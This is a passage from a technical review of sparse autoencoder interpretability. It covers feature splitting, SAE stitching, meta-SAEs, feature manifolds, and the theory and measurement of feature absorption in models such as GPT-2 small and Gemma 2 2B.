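Chanin and colleagues do not consider the "L" split a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to identify, and whether one latent or two is more convenient depends on the task. Someone studying capitalisation would want both latents, while someone studying spelling could add their activations.

Splitting does more harm when the network uses a general concept that no single latent represents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the network responds to punctuation as such, a researcher has to find all of these latents and recognise that they belong together. Feature absorption is related to splitting but more harmful, because the general latent still exists and it is easy to miss the cases where it fails to fire.

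A network may represent a general concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, even when the network represents them.

Splitting can help when the original latent was polysemantic. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe each concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets ReLU latents can pick out. The inputs that activate a ReLU latent all lie on one side of a flat boundary. In the colour plane, a single latent therefore cannot pick out pale colours, which lie near the centre with strong colours all around them. Three latents can, if their boundaries form a triangle around the centre and a colour counts as pale only when all three are active. A wider dictionary has more boundaries,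 so combinations of its latents can isolate more concepts.

However, no number of flat boundaries can isolate the strong colours this way. Any region on the active side of several flat boundaries contains every point between its members, and the pale colours lie between the strong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not always solve polysemanticity, especially when a latent would have to separate a narrower concept from the rest of a broader one that contains it. Their results also cover only which latents could exist, not whether training finds them.

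### SAE stitching

A letter probe tests one concept at a time. To find out what all the extra latents in a larger SAE do, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from the larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Each latent contributes separately to the output, so a researcher can add one without changing the others.

Whether the addition helps depends on what the smaller SAE already reconstructs. Let r be the smaller SAE's error on an input, x − x̂. Adding a latent with activation z and a decoder direction d of length one changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to

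‖r − zd‖² = ‖r‖² − 2z(r·d) + z²

The error falls only if r·d is greater than z/2, which means that more than half of what the latent contributes must be missing from the existing reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already represents a feature perfectly and the new latent adds it again, the reconstruction contains the feature twice, and the error rises by z².

Testing every combination of latents would take far too long. Leask and colleagues therefore use the similarity of decoder directions as a cheap predictor, and proceed in four steps:

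1. Compare the decoder direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one, and record the highest cosine similarity.
2. Label the latent novel if this maximum is below a threshold, and label it a reconstruction latent otherwise.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller SAE.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold. For each connected group of latents, remove the members that belong to the smaller SAE and insert those from the larger one.

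The groups matter because one old latent may correspond to several new ones, and vice versa. If only one latent from a split were moved into the smaller SAE, that SAE would either represent part of the concept twice or lose the rest of it.

Most of the experiments used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 and a threshold of 0.7. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They lowered the threshold to 0.4 for this pair because the point at which additional latents began to do harm was lower. In both models, the four steps lead gradually from the smaller SAE to something close to the larger one. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, also reports the two kinds of latent in Pythia-410M.

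### How many of the extra latents are new

In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) counted as novel. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE activates on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the "make sure" latent is only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was evidently missing information that the new latent supplies.

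An earlier account of the experiment by Bussmann and Leask reports what happened when they inserted each of the 1,536 latents on its own:

| Label | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Cosine similarity therefore predicts the direction of the change for 1,226 latents, or 80%. Its predictions are right for 96% of the novel group but only 68% of the reconstruction group, where the other 32% reduced the error despite closely resembling an existing latent. The share of the larger dictionary that is new depends on the definition, since 59% of its latents improve the smaller SAE but only 43% have an unfamiliar direction. Bussmann and Leask give a rounder overall figure of 35% and call their choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary. There seems to be good evidence that both groups exist, but not for any exact proportion.

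Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of equal width and found that 94% of latents had a partner above the threshold, so about 6% counted as novel. This is far below the 43% in the wider SAE, which suggests that most of the wider SAE's novel latents result from its width.

Inserting all 657 novel latents into the 768-latent SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the 768-latent SAE's, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement. Inserting them also makes the code less sparse, because each one adds activations and removes none. Bussmann and Leask later built an SAE from the 768 original latents and the 657 novel ones and retrained its decoder. Its L0 was 53, compared with 35 for the 768-latent SAE and 40 for the 1,536-latent SAE. Some of the reduction in error could therefore come from using more latents per input.

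Most individual swaps of reconstruction latents had the opposite effect, slightly raising the error and lowering L0. Over the whole sequence of swaps, though, Leask and colleagues report that the error also fell on average. Latents from one SAE learn to complement each other during training, which may be why swapping many groups works better than a single swap would suggest. The reconstruction latents mainly make the code sparser.

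The usual scores can hide the separate effects of novel and reconstruction latents. Between widths of 3,072 and 98,304, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.14. Novel latents alone would have raised L0, so reconstruction latents must have offset much of that increase. The gains from doubling the width also shrank, from an 18% cut in error for the first doubling (768 to 1,536) to only 6% for the last (49,152 to 98,304).

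Bussmann and Leask used stitching to build wider dictionaries. They started with the 768-latent SAE, added only the latents from each larger SAE that were not similar to any already included, and retrained the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, the combined dictionary had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the combined dictionaries also activate many more latents. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. This makes the comparison less favourable, because an ordinary SAE trained with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a higher L0 and a lower error.

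### Meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents were similar to two or more latents in the smaller SAE. Ordinary splitting does not explain this, since it would give each new latent one parent, but combinations such as "blue square" do. To look for combinations throughout a dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They call it a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. It represents each decoder direction d of the original SAE as

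d ≈ a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + c

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the directions of the meta-latents, c is a bias, and most of the coefficients a are zero. No text enters this training. The only data are the decoder directions, one for each latent.

The main meta-SAE was trained on 49,152 decoder directions from one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used BatchTopK to keep an average of four active for each direction. It decomposed a latent that responds to references to Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

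To test whether such descriptions are informative, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each latent and meta-latent. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latent explanations they matched best. For a random sample of 1,000 latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latent explanations therefore contain some information about the latent, although the test was fairly easy because the four alternatives were chosen at random. Distinguishing a latent for Einstein from one for Newton would be much harder than distinguishing it from one for commas.

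Many of the meta-latents also closely matched latents in the narrower SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latent directions with their nearest matches and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in a large SAE are often combinations of latents from a smaller one, and so are not canonical features, which would have to be indivisible.

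### Does having parts make a latent less basic?

The evidence for shared structure is strong. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions using four meta-latents for each. If the decoder directions and meta-latents were all random vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of the 2,304 meta-latents would explain roughly 5%. The other 45% of the variance is unexplained, so adding together scientist, Germany, fame and the rest does not fully recover the Einstein direction. What is left over may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

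The meta-SAE also has the same kind of constraints as the SAE it analyses. It has to represent 49,152 directions with 2,304 entries, about one for every 21 directions, while using only four at a time. It can do this only by finding components that many directions share. If a network had a separate, basic feature for each of 50 cities, with similar directions because they lead to similar predictions, a meta-SAE would still save entries by learning a meta-latent for cities. This size limit may partly explain why the meta-latents resemble latents from a narrow SAE, since both dictionaries have to summarise.

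The colour plane shows why a decomposition alone cannot establish which level is basic. Adding the red direction (1, 0) to the green direction (−0.5, 0.87) gives the yellow direction (0.5, 0.87), so yellow appears to consist of red and green. But adding yellow to the magenta direction (0.5, −0.87) gives (1, 0), so red equally appears to consist of yellow and magenta. Both sums are exact, so calling red a part of yellow instead of the reverse needs a justification beyond the geometry.

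One candidate is how the network uses the direction. If a later layer responds to the full Einstein combination in a way that no single part produces, the combination is a working unit of the network, even though its direction has parts. If later layers respond only to the separate parts, the Einstein latent mainly records that these parts often occur together in text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly argues that splitting calls for a causal test of whether the split latents play distinct roles. Meta-latents and cosine similarities don't provide such a test.

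A unit may also be useful without being basic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, and in their own tests no width was best for everything. When they used the single best latent to classify texts in eight datasets, the relation between width and accuracy varied by dataset. In another test, they switched off the latents for one concept and measured how much more this damaged a probe for that concept than probes for other concepts. Wider SAEs generally scored lower, though not at every increase in width.

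### Curved features and unlimited splitting

The parts of a split described so far are distinct cases, such as letters or digits, but a feature can also vary continuously. For example, researchers have found that when the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 reconstruct activations for the names of weekdays, the reconstructions form a cycle, which takes two dimensions. Such a feature is called a feature manifold. It occupies a curve or surface within several dimensions, and an SAE can cover it with any number of latents.

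A reader of Bussmann and Leask's account suggested distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the latents from a split activate together. Latents for distinct cases would rarely do so, while latents that span a space, as red, green and blue span the space of colours, often would. This test would be informative, but a sparse SAE can blur the distinction. If it covers a circle with many narrow latents, only one or two activate at any point, so the points look like separate cases even though the circle is continuous.

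Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the total loss kept falling slightly as the SAE covered the circle with more and narrower latents, levelling off only after dozens. In a simpler case that can be calculated directly, where the latents are evenly spaced and exactly one is active, the average squared error is 18% of the input's squared length with 4 latents, 5% with 8, and 0.6% with 24. Adding latents therefore improves the reconstruction even though the circle is a single feature.

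The question is then whether an SAE will spend its latents on covering common manifolds more finely instead of learning rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ of the N latents. If L(n) is the loss on one occurrence of a feature that has n latents, the SAE minimises

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + … , subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N

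Suppose first that every feature is either on or off. One latent reduces the loss on a feature from 1 to the sparsity cost λ, and more latents for the same feature don't reduce it further. With N latents, the best allocation gives one to each of the N most frequent features, so each extra latent goes to a new feature.

Now suppose that the loss on every feature keeps falling as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a large β means that extra latents on the same feature soon stop helping. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. This makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β), and there are two outcomes:

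- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large N becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find something new falls towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, with β far below α, and all the others were either on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all its other latents represented the manifold.

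Michaud and colleagues assume in their model that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. They acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second. They also leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because neither exponent is known.

To estimate α, they measured how often each latent in two Gemma Scope SAEs activates and ranked the latents from most to least frequent. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents correspond to features. This contradicts their own formula, in which the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. A distribution this flat is outside the model's range and would, if anything, favour the harmless regime. They also estimate α from the rate at which language models improve with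 size, which gives 0.07 or 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The SAE apparently learned one latent for each direction along every axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause runaway splitting in practice, since real features do seem to vary in strength.

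They also looked for crowded latents in trained SAEs. If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be nearly parallel. Few latents were this close in Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, with 262,000 latents, that neighbour was always dead, so the two latents were not covering different parts of a manifold. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. In SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, a larger share of latents had a near-parallel neighbour, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

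The check would reveal many latents crowded onto a circle more readily than latents spread over a high-dimensional manifold, where even thousands can stay well apart. Stitching has the same limitation. If a circle already has eight evenly spaced latents, a new latent on it is always within 22.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. On a thinly covered high-dimensional manifold, a new latent's highest similarity to the existing ones could fall below 0.7, and it would count as novel even though it only fills a gap in a feature the smaller SAE already partly covered.

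## Feature absorption: why training for sparsity produces it

The lowercase and uppercase latents for the letter L together still cover the letter. Feature absorption divides a concept less cleanly, because it leaves a general latent with exceptions. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a dictionary has one latent for female names and another for "Lily", and the general latent may come to activate on every female name except Lily.

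In feature absorption, the general latent becomes inactive on certain inputs, and the specific latent's decoder direction gains a component of the general feature, so the reconstruction still contains that feature. A latent that only misses faint cases of its concept does not show absorption, because no other latent supplies the missing component.

Together, the two name latents still cover all female names. But the "Lily" latent looks like a latent for a single name, and its share of the general feature can be small. Someone inspecting the inputs that activate the general latent will see female names, with no sign that it stays inactive on "Lily". Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the term "feature absorption", found such a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for tokens that start with S stays inactive on "short".

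Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent, though the parent can occur alone. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so the "short" feature is a child of the "starts with S" feature.

### An experiment with four known features

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a setting where they knew every feature. They represented four features as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always with a strength of one. Each input was the sum of the vectors for the features present. They then trained a ReLU SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million inputs. Because the SAE had enough latents for every feature and the vectors were perpendicular, neither a shortage of latents nor interference between features could cause mistakes.

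When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions matched one feature.

In the next run, feature 1 still occurred on 5% of inputs, but only where feature 0 was also present. This made it a child of feature 0. The SAE now learned the following latents:

| Latent | Activates when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
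| 1 | feature 1 is present | features 0 and 1 |
| 2 | feature 3 is present | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 is present | feature 2 |

Latent 0 has the right decoder direction, so comparing decoder directions with the true features would not reveal its fault, which is that its encoder contains feature 1 with a negative sign. Latent 1's encoder is right, but its decoder mixes the two features.

### What the absorbed code saves

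Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's. The parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. In the faithful code, each feature has its own latent. In the absorbed code, the child latent's decoder vector points along u + v. If decoder vectors must have length one, this vector is (u + v)/√2, and the latent needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) to rebuild u + v.

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful code (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbed code (parent latent, child latent) |
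|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

An encoder can produce the absorbed code exactly. The parent latent's encoder direction is u − v, which gives 1 when only the parent feature is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both features are. The child latent's is √2 v, which gives 0 and 1.41 for the same two inputs. Apart from the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in either code, both codes can reconstruct every input perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, and even a very weak penalty favours absorption.

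In the example of colours and shapes, the same gain in sparsity required nine latents instead of six. A hierarchy requires no extra latents. The parent occurs either alone or with the child, so two latents are enough for either code.

If the two features were independent, the child would occur without the parent on 3.75% of inputs. The absorbed dictionary would have a squared error of at least 0.5 on each of those inputs, because its only latent containing v also adds u. This error explains why the SAE recovered the features in the first run.

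### The proof with the parameter δ

The table compares two finished dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls all the way from one to the other. They describe a family of dictionaries with a parameter δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- The parent latent has the encoder direction u − δv and the decoder direction u.
- The child latent has the encoder direction v and the decoder direction v + δu.

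If only the parent is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is u. If both are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. The average L1 of the pair is

P(parent alone) + (2 − δ) P(both)

which falls as δ rises, at a rate equal to P(both). For the four-feature experiment it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

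That final value is below the 0.27 in the table because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. With the usual constraint on length, the child latent's activation becomes √(1 + δ²), and the average L1 becomes

P(parent alone) + (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) P(both)

This expression also falls steadily between δ = 0 and δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds, but the reduction is smaller. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar argument for features of any strength. One latent that carries two perpendicular components needs an activation equal to the hypotenuse of the right triangle they form, which is shorter than the other two sides combined.

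The proof assumes perpendicular features of constant strength, a strict hierarchy, no biases, and other latents that already represent the remaining features perfectly. Because it considers only dictionaries in the δ family, it shows that absorption can lower a faithful dictionary's loss but leaves open whether some other dictionary is even better. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that, for two nested features, the best possible dictionary is the absorbed one, with one latent for the parent and one for the joint direction.

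The formula also suggests why the exceptions look arbitrary. The saving is proportional to how often the child occurs, and it requires the child to have its own latent. The exceptions would then depend on which words are common enough to get their own latents, which is unrelated to the parent concept. A wider dictionary has room for more such words, so by this argument it should have more exceptions.

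### Absorption without a penalty

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but each active latent takes up one of the k places, so absorption frees a place that the SAE can use to reconstruct something else. Suppose k = 2 and an input contains a parent, its child and an unrelated feature, all of strength one. A faithful dictionary has to leave out one of the three, which gives a squared error of 1. An absorbed dictionary represents the parent and child with one latent and the unrelated feature with the other, so the error is zero.

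Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE and 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features each occurred on 15% of inputs. With k = 2, the SAE showed a clear absorption pattern. The average input contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the two active latents the SAE was allowed. Absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child, which reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, within the limit.

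An L1 penalty falls with every small increase in δ, but the number of active latents falls only when the parent latent becomes completely inactive. The BatchTopK result indicates that training can reach the absorbed code even without a penalty that falls gradually.

### Partial absorption

In the first experiments every feature had a strength of exactly one. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent latent often remained weakly active:

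| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. It occurs because a single latent always adds the parent and the child in the same proportion, so it cannot adjust when only the parent's strength changes. The figures fit this explanation closely. An activation of 1.27 that supplies 1.00 of the child also supplies √(1.27² − 1²), or 0.78, of the parent. The parent latent adds the remaining 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At a strength of 0.75 nothing remains to add, so the parent latent is inactive.

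A researcher who uses the parent latent's activation to measure the parent feature would read 0.22 where the true value is 1.00, and would conclude that the parent is absent in the last row. The correction is worthwhile under an L1 penalty because a weak activation adds little to the loss. Under TopK it uses one of the k active latents and reduces the squared error by only 0.05, so TopK SAEs probably lean towards full absorption in such cases.

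Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is not strict. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.00. These activations imply that the child latent's decoder direction had tilted about 18 degrees towards the parent. The tilt causes a squared error of about 0.1 on the rare inputs where the child occurs alone. For a small tilt, the L1 penalty falls in proportion to the angle, while the error grows only with its square, so a slight tilt lowers the loss even when the penalty is weak. In a similar run, a penalty four times as strong made the absorption complete. The parent latent was then inactive whenever the child was present, and the squared error on inputs with the child alone was about 0.5.

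### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In all these cases, each affected latent's encoder direction differs from its decoder direction. The parent latent has to detect u − v but add u, which is impossible if the two directions must be the same. A parent latent with the direction u has an inner product of 1 with both u and u + v, so no bias can make it active on the first and inactive on the second.

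Tying the encoder and decoder directions removes absorption in the four-feature setting, where the SAE recovers all the true features. It also removes absorption with ten features in nine dimensions, which have to overlap slightly, but the reconstruction is no longer perfect. This is probably because a tied encoder, unlike an untied one, cannot adjust its directions to cancel interference.

An L1 penalty can favour absorption even when the encoder is ideal. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses the case where every input receives the best possible code, whatever encoder that would take. It shows that under an L1 penalty an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is, unless their directions coincide. A faithful child latent is active only when its parent is, so the two cannot both appear. The absorbed pair can, because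 its two latents are never active together. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the parts is the category "none of the other parts". Tying the directions avoids absorption by preventing the SAE from reaching a code with a lower loss.

### Whether trained SAEs behave as the theory predicts

Dorrell looked for the forbidden pairs in an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He found none among the 3,700 latents that activated often enough to test, which form about 14 million pairs. Some appeared when he ran the same SAE on text unlike its training data, such as French Wikipedia or code. One latent, which responds to French loan words in English, was active on so much of the French text that it was active everywhere a latent for words like "as" was. However, a pair usually passes the check if the child latent is active without the parent latent on even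 one input, so the result rules out strict hierarchies among the latents but provides little evidence about approximate ones.

Plascencia's results fit the theory less well. He trained SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to 128 parent–child pairs. In 200 runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and none learned a latent that met his criterion for merging two features. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave the same result. The reconstruction error was tiny, but hardly any latents matched a true feature, and the SAEs with 256 latents activated 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were features present. Arranging every feature into a parent–child pair made almost no difference.

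Part of the discrepancy comes from the different settings. With no hierarchy, Plascencia's inputs contained an average of eight overlapping features, while those in the four-feature experiment contained an average of 0.4 features, with no overlap. The absorption proof starts from a dictionary that already matches the features, and Plascencia's SAEs never came close to such a dictionary. His criterion also excludes mild cases, since for perpendicular features it would count an absorbed latent only if δ were above about 0.5. The experiment does not contradict the proof, but it is a good reason not to assume that training finds the dictionary with the lowest loss.

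The literature also uses the word absorption in nearly the opposite sense. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider inputs that contain k children of one parent at once, where each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular remainder of length α. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, one latent per child costs kλ and leaves no error. A single latent for the parent costs λ but loses the remainders, for a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper if

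λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two children and α² = 0.5, for example, λ has to exceed 1 for the parent's latent to replace the children's, and the reconstruction then loses whatever distinguished the children. With only one child present, using the child's latent always gives a lower loss. Its direction already includes the parent's, so Chanin and colleagues call this code absorbed. Feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, is a separate distortion.

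### Error or efficient code

In the four-feature experiment, the absorbed dictionary was the better solution to the SAE's training problem. Calling it an error assumes that the parent is a separate feature, present in every input that contains the child, and that its latent should activate whenever the parent is present. The experiment guarantees the first assumption by including the parent's direction in every input that contains the child, yet the parent latent activates on only 80% of the inputs where the parent is present. For a language model, calling absorption an error requires evidence that the network also represents and uses the parent on the inputs where the parent latent is inactive. These misses matter most when a latent is used as a detector. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour, where a missed case could be the important one.

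One can instead regard the code as a compressed description. If the child feature is present, the parent must be too, so activating the parent's latent as well adds no information. Zhang and colleagues' geometric account defines a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a latent form a concept whether or not people have a word for it. By that definition, "starts with S, except for short" is as legitimate a concept as "starts with S", and the mismatch is between the dictionary and human vocabulary. But this defence of absorption works only for a reader who knows the exceptions and can add the parent back.

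The absorbed code also requires the hierarchy to hold on new data. If the child appears without its parent after training, the input is v alone. The absorbed code still gives the child latent its usual activation of 1.41 and reconstructs u + v, which adds an absent parent and produces a squared error of 1. The faithful code reconstructs the input perfectly. For the same reason, a researcher who increases the child latent's activation to change the network's behaviour would also strengthen the parent.

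Jin and colleagues trace both splitting and absorption to the way the loss treats each input separately. The loss doesn't reward the SAE for using the same latent to represent a feature across different inputs, and researchers need that consistency for a latent to have a stable meaning. It seems better to describe the disagreement by saying that the code is efficient by the measure used in training, but that this measure leaves out the consistency researchers want.

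Dorrell argues that the loss breaks up hierarchies even where the network represents them. An inactive parent latent is therefore no evidence that the network has dropped the parent feature on that input. Determining whether it has requires measuring the parent feature independently, for example with a linear probe, and intervening to test whether the network still uses it.

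## How absorption is measured in language models

To test a language model for absorption, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check without using the SAE. Most concepts don't qualify. For example, nobody has a complete list of texts that express doubt. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because anyone can check the first letter of a token. The model receives "short" as a single unit, not as separate letters, so it has to learn during training that this unit starts with S. Spelling also provides a hierarchy, since every token that starts with S is a possible child of "starts with S".

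### The first-letter task

Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", where the correct next token is D. Gemma 2 2B does well on this task for both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer. Chanin and colleagues applied the SAE and a linear probe to the residual-stream activation at the token "dog". They trained one probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing.

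A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also measured the effect on the model's answer. The measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (mean logit of the 25 other letters)

They ablated a latent by setting its activation to zero, then recorded how far m fell. Replacing the model's activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction would also change the answer, so they added the reconstruction error back. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged until a latent is ablated.

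Because m subtracts the mean logit of the 25 wrong letters, it changes little when an ablation raises only one of them. If that logit rises by 5, m falls by only 0.2, even though the model may now prefer that letter. Subtracting the highest wrong logit instead of the mean would reveal this. Chanin and colleagues tried that version on layers 0 to 3 and got results with nearly the same shape and slightly more absorption.

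"A is for Absorption" tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. To cover other models and designs, it also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

For each letter, "A is for Absorption" picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. No SAE matched the probe's F1 score. At low L0, the chosen latents rarely activated on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. At high L0, they activated on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones. A missed token counts as absorption only if another latent supplies the missing feature.

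### Latents 6510 and 1085

The clearest case comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. If it never activated on other tokens, this score would mean it activates on 68% of the tokens that start with S. One token it misses is "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell.

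On "short", latent 1085 activates instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. This shows that the model's answer depends on latent 1085. To test which part of the latent matters, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from it and repeated the ablation, so that it took away only the rest. The effect disappeared, so the spelling depended on the probe direction, even though a cosine similarity of 0.12 means that this direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length.

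This is the kind of evidence needed to call absorption an error and not just an efficient code. The network represents "starts with S" on the token "short" and uses it to answer, but anyone reading the activation of latent 6510 would conclude that it does not.

### The absorption rate

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a procedure:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probes. The first is the best single latent, and each further latent counts if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, as in their test for splitting.
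2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens. They used integrated gradients, a faster approximation that adds up the gradient of m as the latent's activation rises from zero to its actual value.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

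The result is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens with that letter that the linear probe classifies correctly

If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass the fourth step, then the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, and the other 90 misses are unexplained.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work equally well, as would almost any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05. Their cosine threshold of 0.025 is very loose. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly 12% of them would exceed the threshold. With 59 active latents, about seven would pass by chance. Chanin and colleagues use this threshold mainly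 to avoid unnecessary ablations, so the evidence for absorption comes almost entirely from the ablation effect. Latent 1085's cosine similarity of 0.12 is nearly six standard deviations from zero and very unlikely to be a coincidence.

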